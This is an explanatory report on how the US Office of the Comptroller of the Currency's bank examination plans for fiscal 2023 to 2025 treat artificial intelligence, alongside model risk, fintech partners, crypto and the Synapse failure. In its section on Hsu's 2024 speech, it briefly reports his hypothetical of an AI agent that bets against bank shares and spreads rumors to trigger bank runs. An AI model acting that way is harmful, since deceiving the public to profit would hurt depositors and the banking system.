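# AI and emerging technology in the OCC's annual Bank Supervision Operating Plans

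## What the operating plan is and how examiners use it

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), created by Congress in 1863, is the bureau of the US Treasury that charters and supervises national banks. Since July 2011 it has also supervised federal savings associations, which began as home-mortgage lenders. It took on that duty under the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Treasury Department's latest count, the OCC supervised 961 national banks and federal savings associations and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks on September 30, 2025, with total assets of about $16.7 trillion. Fees charged to the banks provide about 94 percent of the agency's funds. The OCC had the equivalent of 3,482 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, and expected to have 2,767 a year later.

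The OCC's examiners cannot look at everything in a thousand institutions, so each year the agency has set out what they should concentrate on in a four- or five-page Bank Supervision Operating Plan. Most of the plan concerns ordinary banking matters such as commercial property loans, interest rates and money laundering, with a few words on artificial intelligence.

### Bank examinations

Bank examiners are government staff who check whether a bank takes excessive risks and whether it obeys the law. The OCC's *Examinations*, an older page for the public, lists the competence of management and the quality of the bank's loans among the main things they look at. Examiners have a legal right to prompt and unrestricted access to a bank's officers, employees and records.

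Every bank must have a full examination, partly on its own premises, every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and has ample capital and good ratings. The rules are in the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), the central booklet of its handbook for examiners, which the OCC last revised substantially in 2019. In 2019 "small" meant less than $3 billion in assets. By November 2026 the OCC had raised the limit to $6 billion, as Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026) reported.

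Examinations also differ by bank size. A community bank usually gets one full examination per cycle, and a generalist examiner usually covers its information technology. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work full time all year. They carry out a series of "target examinations", each on one product, function or risk, which together make up the full examination that the law requires. A target examination could cover a large bank's use of AI in lending, while at a community bank examiners would more likely ask a few questions about it during a general review.

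The OCC may also examine work that an outside company performs for a bank, such as processing its transactions. Regulators examine these service providers on a separate cycle of 24, 36 or 48 months, depending on the priority they give each one, with at least one interim review between examinations.

### From the plan to the examination

The OCC's Committee on Bank Supervision writes the operating plan, and the agency issues it around the start of the fiscal year in October. The plan covers the national banks, federal savings associations, and US branches and agencies of foreign banks that the OCC supervises, as well as the service providers it examines.

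According to the OCC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Bank Supervision Operating Plan*, the committee aligns its priorities with the agency's strategic plan for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 and with the priorities of the National Risk Committee. The National Risk Committee is made up of senior OCC officials who supervise banks of all sizes or write supervisory policy, and it monitors risks across the banking system. The OCC's *Fiscal Year 2023 Bank Supervision Operating Plan* also aligns its priorities with both.

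In the years these plans cover, two operating units did most of the OCC's supervision, one for large banks and one for midsize and community banks. Each based its own plan on the agency-wide one. The objectives were similar, but managers were to adjust them for each bank's size, complexity and risk.

Next comes the supervisory strategy, the OCC's plan for examining one particular bank. The examiner responsible for the bank writes it before each examination cycle, with help from specialists, and a superior approves it. A strategy has three layers:

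- objectives, which are the goals of supervision at that bank;
- activities, each of which must serve at least one objective;
- work plans, which fix the scope, the timing and the number of examiner days.

The operating plan is one of seven things that the OCC's handbook lists for examiners to draw on here. The others include the bank's ratings and history, the examinations that the law requires, economic conditions and industry trends. A priority in the plan can therefore matter a good deal at one bank and almost not at all at another.

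A bank's examination cycle also need not match the plan's fiscal year, which begins in October. A small bank on an 18-month cycle that had its full examination in September 2024 could go through all of fiscal year 2025 without another one, although its examiner would have kept in touch and reviewed its condition in the meantime.

Before the examination, the examiner in charge reviews the strategy, asks the bank for documents and writes a memo that assigns the work. The team then meets with management, tests records and controls, and discusses preliminary conclusions at an exit meeting. The OCC generally sends the bank the results of individual activities in a supervisory letter, and it sends the board of directors a full report of examination at least once per cycle.

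If examiners find a practice that the bank must correct, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a confidential written finding. Under the 2019 handbook, an MRA could rest on any departure from sound governance, internal control or risk management. The examiner had to describe the concern, its cause, its likely consequence, the corrective action and the bank's commitment to carry it out. An uncorrected MRA could lead to an enforcement action. The OCC has since narrowed the grounds. Under a new rule, as summarized by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), examiners can issue an MRA only for a violation of banking law or for actual or threatened material harm to the bank's finances. The rule took effect on November 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

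Strategies, examination reports and MRAs are confidential. An outsider can read what the OCC asked its examiners to look at, but usually not what they found at a given bank.

Examiners also compare banks through horizontal assessments, in which the OCC asks several banks the same question at about the same time. For example, it might ask ten lenders how they test credit scores bought from vendors. One lender's testing may seem reasonable until examiners see that the other nine do much more. If all ten share a weakness, there may be a problem in the industry or in the OCC's own guidance. The plans for fiscal years 2023 and 2025 both provide for horizontal assessments but don't name topics, so they don't show whether the OCC ran one on AI.

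Priorities can also change during the year. For updates, the OCC refers readers of the plan to its *Semiannual Risk Perspective*, a public report on risks in the banks it supervises. The OCC's page for the report lists November 12, 2026 as the date of the latest issue. The National Risk Committee, whose priorities shape the plan in October, is also responsible for the report.

### What the plan does not do

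The operating plan places no legal duty on banks. Its instructions are for OCC managers and examiners. A bank's duties come from statutes, regulations, orders and the conditions that the OCC attaches to its approvals. An examiner who thinks that a bank has neglected one of the year's priorities cannot cite it for breaching the plan. He or she has to find a violation of law, or a practice bad enough to justify an MRA. (The Semiannual Risk Perspective has no more legal force. In the OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026) there is an explicit statement that the report sets no policy and interprets no law.)

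The plan's priorities add to the baseline work that examiners do every year, so examiners can also check things the plan does not list, including other technologies. In the fiscal 2025 plan, the priorities apply only "when applicable". Including a technology in the plan does not mean that the OCC disapproves of it.

Banks and their lawyers nevertheless read the plan closely to see what questions they are likely to face. The OCC has encouraged them to. In an undated release carried by Mondo Visione, Grace Dailey, then the agency's chief national bank examiner, described the operating plan as the foundation for the strategies of individual banks. She added that publishing the results of the plan "frames our expectations" of banks. A bank may be legally free to ignore the plan, but the examiners who will rate it have been told to follow the plan, so a prudent compliance officer will probably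 prepare for the topics listed.

### Model risk and third-party risk

Examiners rely heavily on two older concepts, model risk and third-party risk, when they look at AI. Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions from a quantitative model that is wrong or misused. Third-party risk arises when a bank relies on an outside firm. To manage it, a bank has to choose the firm carefully, agree on suitable terms, monitor the work and be able to end the relationship.

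When the three plans appeared, the main US guidance on model risk was a 2011 document from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document how each one worked and where it could fail, and have people independent of the developers test it at the start and during use. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge and standing to force changes. They applied all this to purchased models too, and asked for more testing of results where a vendor kept the workings secret.

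The banking agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on third-party risk in June 2023. They described it as relevant to all of a bank's third-party relationships, according to regreport.info (2023).

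Suppose that a midsize bank buys an AI tool from a vendor to score applicants for personal loans. The vendor built the tool on the records of several other lenders. The bank feeds in an application and receives a number, which largely decides whether the applicant gets the loan. An examiner might ask questions like these:

| Stage | Model risk | Third-party risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | Do the borrowers in the vendor's data resemble this bank's applicants? | Did the bank check the vendor's finances, staff and security? |
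| In the contract | Will the bank get enough information to test the score? | Can the bank audit the vendor, and who is liable for a data breach? |
| In daily use | Do low-scoring borrowers still default more often than high-scoring ones? | Does anyone at the bank track outages, subcontractors and changes to the service? |
| When something goes wrong | Who can override the score or stop using it? | Can the bank move to another vendor, and how long would that take? |

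The two sets of questions can have quite different answers. Suppose the vendor predicts that 2 in 100 borrowers in a certain score band will default, but at this bank 5 in 100 do. The vendor may be solvent, secure and punctual, but the bank has a model risk problem because the model does not fit its customers and it is making loans at the wrong price. Now suppose the predictions are accurate, but a competitor buys the vendor and withdraws the product at 90 days' notice. The bank then has a third-party problem, which is serious if it has let go of the staff who used to assess loans by hand.

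These questions often overlap. Many vendors treat the workings of a score as a trade secret, and a bank that signs a contract without rights to documentation may later be unable to validate the model. The poor contract is a failure of third-party risk management that creates model risk. The bank is also still the lender, and US credit law entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons. "The vendor's software gave a low score" is not specific enough. Examiners would treat the adequacy of those reasons, and whether the tool disadvantages applicants of a particular race or sex, as matters of consumer protection and fair lending.

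Little of this is specific to AI. A bank that bought a conventional statistical score in 2005 faced most of the same questions. The OCC took a similar view in spring 2026, when it wrote that many risks of AI are the same as those of models and tools that don't use it. But it saw distinct difficulties with generative AI, which produces new text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. These include a lack of explainability and validation methods that the industry is still developing. Whether the bank in the example has such difficulties depends on what it bought from the vendor. A score that a conventional machine-learning model computes from income and payment history is much easier to test than one that depends on a language model's reading of an applicant's bank statements.

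### Comptrollers since 2017

The Comptroller of the Currency heads the OCC, normally for a five-year term. When the post is vacant, the First Deputy Comptroller, whom the Treasury Secretary designates, runs the agency as Acting Comptroller. The OCC's *Previous Acting Comptrollers of the Currency* shows that this has happened often in recent years. The OCC issued its plans for fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025 under the same Acting Comptroller, Michael Hsu, so differences between them cannot reflect a change of Comptroller.

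- **Thomas Curry**, Comptroller from 2012 until his term ended in 2017.
- **Keith Noreika**, acting, for seven months in 2017, according to regreport.info's *Otting’s departure sets some milestones* (2020).
- **Joseph Otting**, Comptroller from 2017 until he resigned in May 2020.
- **Brian Brooks**, acting, from May 29, 2020 to January 14, 2021, the dates in his official biography, the OCC's *Brian P. Brooks*.
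- **Blake Paulson**, acting, from January to May 2021.
- **Michael Hsu**, acting, from May 10, 2021 to February 10, 2025, according to Dodd Frank Update. **In office for the fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025 plans.**
- **Rodney Hood**, acting, from February to July 2025.
- **Jonathan Gould**, Comptroller since July 15, 2025, the date in the OCC's *Leadership* page.

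## The plans for fiscal years 2023 and 2024

The OCC (2022) released its plan for fiscal year 2023 on October 6, 2022, a few days after the year began. Examiners were to focus that year on the effects of inflation, rising interest rates and a possible recession, but the plan's 13 priorities also include cybersecurity, fair lending and climate risk. Artificial intelligence comes up once, on the last page, in a paragraph on "Fintech and digital assets" under the broader heading "New products and services". ("Fintech" is short for financial technology, and people also use it for the companies that sell it.)

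In that paragraph the OCC told examiners to identify banks that were making significant changes to their operations with new technology, and to evaluate how each bank carried out the change and whether its governance was adequate. The OCC's examples were cloud computing, AI, digitalized risk management, and banking-as-a-service, in which a bank supplies accounts or payments that another company offers under its own brand.

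If a bank's loan officers used to decide on small business loans and a machine-learning tool now approves most of them, an examiner following the plan would ask who approved the switch, who tested the tool beforehand, and what the bank would do if the tool performed badly. A bank that had run the same tool unchanged since 2018 would not obviously fall under this entry, but examiners could still look at the tool in their ordinary review of lending. The OCC did not define "significant" in the plan, so examiners had to judge for themselves whether, say, a new customer chatbot qualified.

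### Where the AI wording came from

The AI wording in this plan is older than Michael Hsu's tenure. The OCC's *Fiscal Year 2020 Bank Supervision Operating Plan* (2019), issued under Joseph Otting, ends its list of priorities with technological innovation, "including use of cloud computing, artificial intelligence, digitalization in risk management processes". The next three plans repeat these three examples in the same order. The examples probably first appeared in the 2019 document, since AI is missing from the previous year's priorities, as listed in regreport.info's *OCC 2019 supervisory op plan targets cybersecurity, CECL, BSA/AML risks, more* (2018).

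| Fiscal year | Head of the OCC | Heading that covers AI | Examiners' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Joseph Otting | Technological innovation and implementation | Focus on the use of the technology; no further detail |
| 2021 | Brian Brooks (acting) | Change management over significant operational changes | Evaluate governance over new technology |
| 2022 | Michael Hsu (acting) | Fintech/Cryptocurrency | Identify banks making significant changes, then evaluate implementation and governance |
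| 2023 | Michael Hsu (acting) | Fintech and digital assets | The same, with banking-as-a-service added to the examples |

*OCC supervisory plan in 2021 focuses on credit and concentration risks* (regreport.info, 2020) gives the 2021 wording, and *Fiscal Year 2022 Bank Supervision Operating Plan* (OCC, 2021) gives the 2022 wording. Under Hsu, the OCC kept the examples, made the instruction more specific and put AI in the same paragraph as crypto. These four plans show little sign that a change of Comptroller altered what the OCC wanted examiners to do about AI.

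The OCC did drop a related instruction on fair lending. Its fiscal 2021 priorities included "new technology used in underwriting processes", which would cover an AI credit score. In the 2022 plan, the OCC referred more generally to changes in a bank's products, services and operating environment. The fair lending entry in the 2023 plan concentrated on redlining (avoiding certain neighborhoods) and biased property appraisals.

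### What the OCC said about banks' AI in 2022

The OCC had much more to say about AI than the plan suggests. Five months earlier, on May 13, 2022, Kevin Greenfield, its deputy comptroller for operational risk policy, testified before a House of Representatives task force on AI. His written testimony, *Statement of Kevin Greenfield* (2022), defined AI as the use of computational tools for tasks that traditionally required human analysis and decisions. This definition is so broad that a conventional credit score would arguably meet it.

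Banks were using AI or introducing it for customer chatbots, credit decisions, fraud prevention, trading, marketing, cybersecurity and the detection of money laundering. Many large banks built their own tools, while vendors increasingly sold them to banks of all sizes. Greenfield also saw benefits for borrowers: a model that took account of rent or utility payments might help people with no conventional credit record to get a loan. He named four key risks:

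- **Explainability.** If a bank's staff can't explain how a tool reaches its results, they can't properly challenge it or confirm that it suits its purpose. A biased credit model could go unnoticed until it had already harmed customers.
- **Data management.** An AI system generally reflects the limits of the data it learned from, and it can amplify errors or bias in them.
- **Privacy and security.** AI needs large volumes of data, much of it sensitive, and corrupted data can compromise the system.
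- **Third parties.** A bank that buys AI needs documentation of the model, agreed limits on how the vendor may use its data, and independent evidence that the service works.

Greenfield argued that the OCC already had the tools to supervise these technologies. He testified that many AI tools would count as models under the 2011 guidance on model risk, and that its key principles applied to them. The OCC had discussed AI in a new booklet on model risk for its examiners in August 2021. For difficult cases, examiners could consult a division of economists and other scientists with doctorates, who assess the strengths and limits of banks' models. Under October 2017 guidance on new products, a bank should assess the risks, have qualified staff, decide who may approve the new activity and within what limits, and have someone independent validate it.

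He did leave open whether that was enough. In March 2021 five federal agencies had asked the public about financial institutions' use of AI and received more than 70 comments. The OCC was now comparing the themes of those comments with its existing documents to look for gaps in guidance, supervision or regulation.

Examiners therefore had a good deal of material to work from besides the single mention of AI in the fiscal 2023 plan. The plan is a poor guide to that material and never uses the term "model risk."

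### Crypto and Interpretive Letter 1179

In the fiscal 2023 plan, the OCC covered crypto in the same paragraph as AI but treated it much more strictly. If a bank offered crypto-related products, examiners were to review its due diligence and whether its staff had the expertise to manage the risks. They were also to check whether the bank had "sought and received a supervisory nonobjection" before starting any of the activities in Interpretive Letter 1179. A supervisory nonobjection is a written statement from the bank's OCC supervisory office that it doesn't object to the bank's proposal.

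The letter, dated November 18, 2021, qualified three earlier ones. According to the OCC's *Summary of Interpretive Letter 1179 Requests*, those had addressed whether banks could hold crypto-assets for customers, hold the reserves behind stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a steady value), and make payments using distributed ledgers (shared transaction records such as blockchains). The OCC (2021) explained in a bulletin that Letter 1179 confirmed these activities were legal, but only if a bank could satisfy its supervisory office that it had adequate controls. The bank had to notify that office in writing of what it intended to do and wait for a written answer before it began, according to Fenwick's *OCC Reaffirms Bank Authority to Engage in Cryptocurrency Activities*.

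The OCC published the fiscal 2022 plan on October 15, 2021, a month before the letter, so the fiscal 2023 plan was the first that could have included this check. The OCC withdrew the letter in March 2025.

The plan contains no such check for AI. A bank could put an AI tool into use and justify it to examiners afterwards. The reason is probably partly legal. It was unclear whether banks could enter the crypto business at all, whereas a bank that uses AI to lend is still lending, which banks have always done, and the OCC had long-standing guidance on the models they use for it. The risks also looked different. In December 2023 the OCC attributed its caution about crypto to high volatility, excessive leverage, concentration within the industry and a lack of comprehensive regulation, none of which is a feature of AI as such.

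### Other technology in the fiscal 2023 plan

Three more entries in the fiscal 2023 plan bear on AI, although none of them names it.

The broadest item covers third parties. Examiners were to determine whether a bank governed its relationships with outside firms, including fintechs, in proportion to their risk. They were to note whether a relationship involved products that customers use directly, whether the bank's operations depended on it, and whether too much of the bank's business relied on one firm. They were also to check that both the bank and the outside firm had enough qualified staff to meet their obligations. These checks would apply to a company that sold a bank an AI service.

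Another entry concerns the allowance for credit losses (ACL), the amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Banks were moving to an accounting standard that requires them to estimate losses over the whole life of a loan, and some bought the estimating method from a vendor. The OCC wanted the allowance documented and properly governed, "including when ACL processes use third-party modeling techniques". This instruction applies whether the vendor's technique is a simple spreadsheet or a machine-learning model.

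In the entry on money laundering and sanctions, examiners were to evaluate "technology and modeling solutions" that banks used for oversight. Banks run software that scans transactions for suspicious patterns, and Greenfield had listed this among the uses of AI. The entry's wording also came from earlier plans. The fiscal 2020 plan has "technology solutions", and the OCC added "modeling" the year after.

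Examiners could therefore review most of a bank's AI under these entries, whether or not they thought of it as AI. This also makes the number of times the plans mention AI a weak measure of how much attention the OCC paid to it.

### Blue Ridge Bank

Formal enforcement documents, unlike examination findings, are usually public, and one gives an idea of what the OCC wanted from a bank that worked with fintechs. Blue Ridge Bank, of Martinsville, Virginia, signed an agreement with the OCC on August 29, 2022, more than five weeks before the fiscal 2023 plan, so the plan can't have prompted the agreement.

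In *Agreement by and between Blue Ridge Bank, National Association* (2022), the OCC found unsafe or unsound practices in the bank's third-party management, controls against money laundering, suspicious activity reporting, and information technology. The bank had 60 days to adopt a written program for its fintech partners. It had to assess each partner's money-laundering risk, monitor the partner's activities, have enough expert staff to oversee the business, and plan how to end the relationship if necessary.

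The bank also needed a nonobjection from the OCC before it took on a new fintech partner or offered anything new through an existing one. It had to send the OCC its due diligence file, any proposed contract and the minutes approving the deal. This process resembles the procedure for crypto, but the OCC imposed it on one bank because of that bank's failings. It would have covered a new AI product offered through a fintech.

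The OCC also addressed model risk at the bank, which used an automated system to watch for suspicious transactions. It required the bank to improve the monitoring of accounts that came through fintechs and then have the system's model independently validated. If a bank tunes a system to local depositors and then takes on thousands of customers through an app, the system may miss the new customers' suspicious payments or produce too many false alarms for the staff to handle.

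Wang (2023) reported in February 2023 that the bank's executives were putting better internal controls ahead of growth in banking-as-a-service. This did not satisfy the OCC. The bank's parent company, Blue Ridge Bankshares (2024), reported in a securities filing that the bank agreed on January 24, 2024 to a consent order, a formal enforcement order that kept most of the agreement's terms and added new ones. The OCC's *Consent Order* cited violations of the rules on money-laundering controls.

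### The June 2023 guidance on third parties

The OCC had referred Blue Ridge to its 2013 third-party guidance and a set of answers to common questions from 2020. On June 6, 2023, less than four months before the fiscal 2024 plan, it withdrew both and replaced them with guidance it issued with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), according to the OCC's *Third-Party Relationships* (2023).

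The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) describes principles for each stage of a relationship and leaves banks to match their effort to the risk. The agencies acknowledged that fintech deals can be unusual, since the bank and the fintech may divide responsibilities in new ways and either may deal with the customer. But they declined to write separate rules for fintechs or to exempt any type of company. Like the operating plans, the guidance creates no legal requirements.

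Several of the agencies' answers to public comments matter for a bank that buys AI. Some commenters pointed out that vendors may refuse to disclose information. The agencies replied that the bank should then try to reduce the risk or decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, and should consider alternatives if it can't. They also wanted banks to look at how a vendor supervises its subcontractors, but did not expect banks to assess every subcontractor themselves. This would apply, for example, when a small software company sells a bank a chatbot that runs on another company's language model.

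### AI under "Operations" in fiscal 2024

The OCC (2023) released the plan for fiscal year 2024 on September 28, 2023, and listed 13 areas of heightened focus. The plan dropped the headings for third parties and for new products and services, under which AI had appeared, and gave "Operations", change management, payments and distributed ledger activities their own headings.

AI moved to "Operations". According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor's summary of that entry, examiners were to look for "unique, innovative, or complex structures" in what a bank offered and in its dealings with outside firms, and then assess them. The examples included AI, distributed ledgers, instant payments and banking-as-a-service. Examiners might also assess a bank's controls over third parties, especially fintechs.

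The fiscal 2023 plan focused on banks making significant changes, while the fiscal 2024 plan focused on unusual or complicated products and relationships. A bank that had used the same lending tool since 2018 could therefore more easily come within the 2024 entry. It is unclear whether that entry covers any use of AI, including an ordinary fraud filter, or only AI in an unusual product or arrangement.

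The plan still addressed change, in a new entry on change management. MorganFranklin, a consultancy that compared the two plans heading by heading, said the entry covered mergers, system conversions, new regulatory requirements and new or modified products. Examiners were to evaluate significant changes in a bank's leadership, operations and risk management, and in its use of third parties for critical activities. A bank introducing AI on a large scale could therefore be examined under both headings. Some of this returned to earlier practice, since change management had been the heading for AI in fiscal 2021 and payments had had its own heading in fiscal 2022.

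In MorganFranklin's view, third-party risk was no less important than before; the OCC had spread it across the entries on cybersecurity, operations, change management and consumer compliance. Treliant, another consultancy, reached the same conclusion in *The OCC Releases its 2024 Fiscal Year Bank Supervision Operating Plan*. Consumer Finance Monitor's summary supports this reading, since it lists fintechs and banking-as-a-service under both consumer compliance and operations. It also lists "underwriting systems" among the changes that examiners should consider in fair lending, similar to the fiscal 2021 instruction on new underwriting technology.

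MorganFranklin expected closer examination of distributed ledgers, particularly of whether banks had people who understood the technology. It rated both that heading and "Operations" as materially expanded or new. Treliant went further, writing that the OCC would treat areas of innovation, including "large-language models/AI", as areas of heightened risk. Neither of the other two summaries mentions language models, so the phrase may be Treliant's own. Both firms sell help with examinations, so they have some reason to make a new plan sound demanding. The three summaries show a new heading and a different test for AI, but AI remains one example among several.

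### The fall 2023 risk report

The OCC's fullest discussion of AI from this period is in its *Semiannual Risk Perspective Fall 2023* (2023), published on December 7, 2023, ten weeks after the fiscal year 2024 plan. The report covers AI as a special topic and gives it a page. ChatGPT had appeared between the two plans, and the OCC noted that large language models had made generative AI much more widely accessible. Banks had adopted AI cautiously.

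The risks are largely those that Greenfield had named, with more emphasis on bias and consumer protection. The OCC added one risk specific to generative AI, which is that a system may give inaccurate answers that look credible. One wrong figure in a fluent summary of a loan file is harder for a bank employee to spot than an absurdly high credit score.

The OCC still expected banks to identify, measure, monitor and control the risks of AI as they would for any other technology, with more effort where the activity was more important or complex. It conceded that its existing guidance might not mention AI expressly, but said the principles in that guidance gave banks a sufficient framework. Greenfield had told Congress 19 months earlier that the agency was looking for gaps in its guidance. In this discussion, the OCC announced no new rules or guidance to fill any gaps.

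The OCC described itself as "technology neutral" and said it supported banks' efforts to find safe uses of AI. It remained cautious about crypto and reminded banks to follow the procedure in Letter 1179. It warned about fintech partnerships, which were becoming more complex as new companies entered the market. Banks were to look for "nested" relationships, in which a bank's fintech partner serves other fintechs without appropriate controls.

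## The plan for fiscal year 2025

The OCC (2024) released its plan for fiscal year 2025 on October 1, 2024, the first day of that fiscal year. The plan has 14 areas of focus in three groups (financial, operational and compliance), and AI is not in any of the headings. The term appears once, under "Enterprise change management", where the OCC gives cloud computing, AI and distributed ledger technology as examples of new products and services. Distributed ledgers had their own heading in the previous year's plan. The 2025 plan does not refer to crypto.

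### AI as a change in the organization

Under this entry, examiners identify banks that are making significant changes in their leadership, operations, risk management or business. The OCC's examples include hiring outside firms for critical work, mergers, system conversions, cost cutting and changes in strategy. Examiners then assess whether the bank's governance suits the change, whether the bank has designed effective controls for it, and whether the bank can hire or keep qualified staff.

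Changes like these can go wrong even when the new product is sound. Suppose a bank introduces an AI system to handle disputed card payments and cuts its disputes team from 40 people to 10. Even if the system does well in tests, an examiner would want to know who approved the cut, where a dispute goes if the system can't resolve it, and whether ten people could cope if the system failed for a week. Examiners can ask these questions without knowing anything about machine learning, which helps the generalist examiners at community banks.

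The drawback is that a model can get worse after a change is complete. A fraud filter from 2021 may miss more and more fraud as criminals adopt new methods, even though the bank has changed nothing. A vendor may also add AI to software the bank has used for years, without anyone at the bank deciding to adopt it. As under the fiscal 2023 plan, examiners would have to find these cases in their ordinary work.

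### Third parties, payments and operations

Fintechs appear in four of the plan's 14 entries. The OCC restored the separate heading for third parties that it had dropped in fiscal 2024, and told examiners to determine when outside firms and their subcontractors, particularly fintechs, pose significant risks. Examiners were to focus most on relationships that support a bank's critical activities. The plan also listed reputation among the third-party risks and gave climate risk a heading, but the OCC dropped both topics during the year.

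The OCC also suggested taking an "enterprise-wide view" of third-party risk. For example, a bank's lending, marketing and call-center departments might each buy a tool from a different vendor. If all three vendors rely on the same company's language model, one outage could stop all three tools, and reviewing one department at a time would probably not reveal that shared dependence.

In the payments entry, the OCC focused on fraud, instant payments and new products, including payment services offered through fintechs. Under consumer compliance, examiners were to check that customers receive clear, accurate and complete information, including about products offered by third parties. A chatbot that misstates an overdraft fee would be a problem under that entry, whether the bank or a fintech runs it.

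The operations entry also lists "legacy system issues and lack of investment in new technology and infrastructure" as a concern. Examiners could therefore question a bank for adopting technology too quickly or for putting off replacing an old system. For new activities, they were to assess the bank's due diligence, its monitoring and how problems reach senior managers.

### Synapse and the July 2024 statement

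The attention to fintechs followed the failure of Synapse Financial Technologies, a company that connected fintech apps with banks. Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024, and asked the court the same day to approve the sale of all its assets for $9.7 million, according to a status report by the bankruptcy trustee, Jelena McWilliams (2024). The sale fell through in May.

In these arrangements, a bank may pool the money of all an app's users in one account, while another company keeps the record of how much each user owns. If the account contains $50 million but the other company's ledger shows that 20,000 users own $55 million, the bank can't tell from its own books whose money is missing or whether the ledger is wrong.

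Something similar happened at Synapse on a larger scale. In June 2024 McWilliams reported that customers had balances of $265 million but the banks held only $180 million for them, an $85 million shortfall, according to NBC Los Angeles. More than 100,000 people could not access their savings. About 85,000 of the customers locked out by late May used one app, Yotta, Banking Dive reported. Almost none of the apps' customers had heard of Synapse, according to Fortune (2025).

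The size of the gap is still uncertain. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* puts it at $65 million to $95 million, after the banks had paid out most of the roughly $219 million they held in May 2024. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) filed a complaint against Synapse on August 21, 2025, and the court entered a judgment on September 12, according to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*. The bureau has since decided to pay customers $46 million from its penalty fund, which probably won't repay all of them in full, according to EMARKETER's *Synapse meltdown comes closer to resolution with CFPB payout*.

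On July 25, 2024, three months after the bankruptcy filing, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued a joint statement on banks that offer deposit accounts through third parties. The OCC's bulletin to banks, *Third-Party Arrangements* (2024), lists the risks, including too much reliance on one source of business, trouble meeting withdrawals, and customers who misunderstand whether deposit insurance covers them. The agencies gave examples of good practice but set no new supervisory expectations, according to the OCC's press release, *Agencies Remind Banks of Potential Risks Associated with Third-Party Deposit Arrangements* (2024).

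The same day, the agencies asked the public for information about bank-fintech arrangements of all kinds, including payments and lending. In the Federal Register's *Request for Information on Bank-Fintech Arrangements Involving Banking Products and Services* (2024), they pointed out that a bank remains responsible for obeying the law however its contracts divide the work. They added that a small bank that comes to depend on a fintech for revenue or deposits can lose control of the relationship and may find it hard to challenge its partner, let alone end the contract. Comments were first due on September 30, but the Federal Reserve's page for the request gives October 30 as the deadline, so the agencies were probably still collecting them when the OCC issued its plan.

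The OCC doesn't mention Synapse in the plan, so the connection is an inference from timing and wording. Two entries describe fintechs as companies that "provide consumers and businesses access to banking products and services", almost exactly the phrase in the July request. But the OCC had already acted against Blue Ridge in 2022, and Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Address Banking Arrangements with Third Parties to Provide Deposit Products* notes that enforcement actions had increased before the July statement, so Synapse probably made an existing priority more urgent.

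### Where models appear

The OCC mentions models in two of the financial entries. Under the entry on the allowance for credit losses, examiners may check for "sound model risk management" in proportion to the bank's size and complexity. The fiscal 2023 plan also covered this allowance but did not use the term "model risk".

The other entry, on assets and liabilities, covers models of interest rates and deposits. Examiners were to focus on back-testing, or comparing a model's earlier predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank with $1 billion in deposits expected to raise the rate it pays by 1.2 percentage points if market rates rose by 4 points, but had to raise it by 2 points to keep its customers. It would pay $8 million a year more in interest than it expected. Interest rates had risen steeply in 2022 and 2023, so examiners could test such models against that period.

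| Entry in the fiscal 2025 plan | AI | Fintechs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise change management | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third-party risks | No | Yes | No |
| Payments | No | Yes | No |
| Consumer compliance | No | Yes | No |
| Operations | No | No | No |
| Allowance for credit losses | No | No | Yes |
| Asset and liability management | No | No | Yes |
| Fair lending | No | No | No |

The fair lending entry lists changes in "credit underwriting" among the things that affect a bank's risk, so examiners could use it to ask about a new AI credit score. In the entry on money laundering, the OCC refers to "operations and systems", where the fiscal 2023 plan had "technology and modeling solutions".

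### Hsu's speech on AI

Four months before the plan, Acting Comptroller Hsu treated AI as a possible threat to the whole financial system. In *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (2024), a June 6 speech to a conference on financial stability, he warned that firms tend to adopt a profitable tool faster than they build controls for it, citing derivatives before the 2008 crisis and crypto before its 2022 slump. Because competition makes it hard to see when to slow down, he wanted banks to decide in advance where they would pause.

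Hsu took the idea of pauses from the history of electronic trading. Computers first gave traders information, then helped them trade, and finally traded on their own. He expected AI to follow the same path, from input to "co-pilot" to agent, with the risks of weak controls rising steeply at each step. In lending, this might mean a tool that summarizes applications, then one that drafts a decision for a loan officer, then one that approves loans itself. Before each step, the bank should have proper controls and know who is accountable.

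This is close to the idea behind the change management entry, and Hsu cited the OCC's 2017 guidance on new products to support it. But the OCC left the three phases out of the plan, so an examiner who read only the plan would not learn that the head of the agency considered an AI agent much riskier than an AI summary.

Hsu also recalled a bank's chief executive telling him that, according to the bank's own analysis, it could use an AI model to safely issue credit cards to a significant portion of the people it had turned down. But the bank could not easily explain the model's decisions, and Hsu questioned whether wider access to credit could make up for uncertain fairness. The plan's fair lending entry does not mention any of this.

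His other main concern was accountability. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a refund, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Hsu thought the airline was much less able to fix the chatbot than the company that ran the underlying language model. He doubted that contracts and lawsuits would be enough, and proposed a shared responsibility framework like the one used in cloud computing. Examiners had no such framework to apply in fiscal 2025.

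The contrast exists partly because Hsu was speaking about threats to the financial system. One of his scenarios was an AI agent that bets against bank shares and then spreads rumors to start bank runs. He also spent much of the speech on criminals who use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. The plan covers fraud and cyberattacks at length but does not specify whether AI is involved.

### What the GAO found

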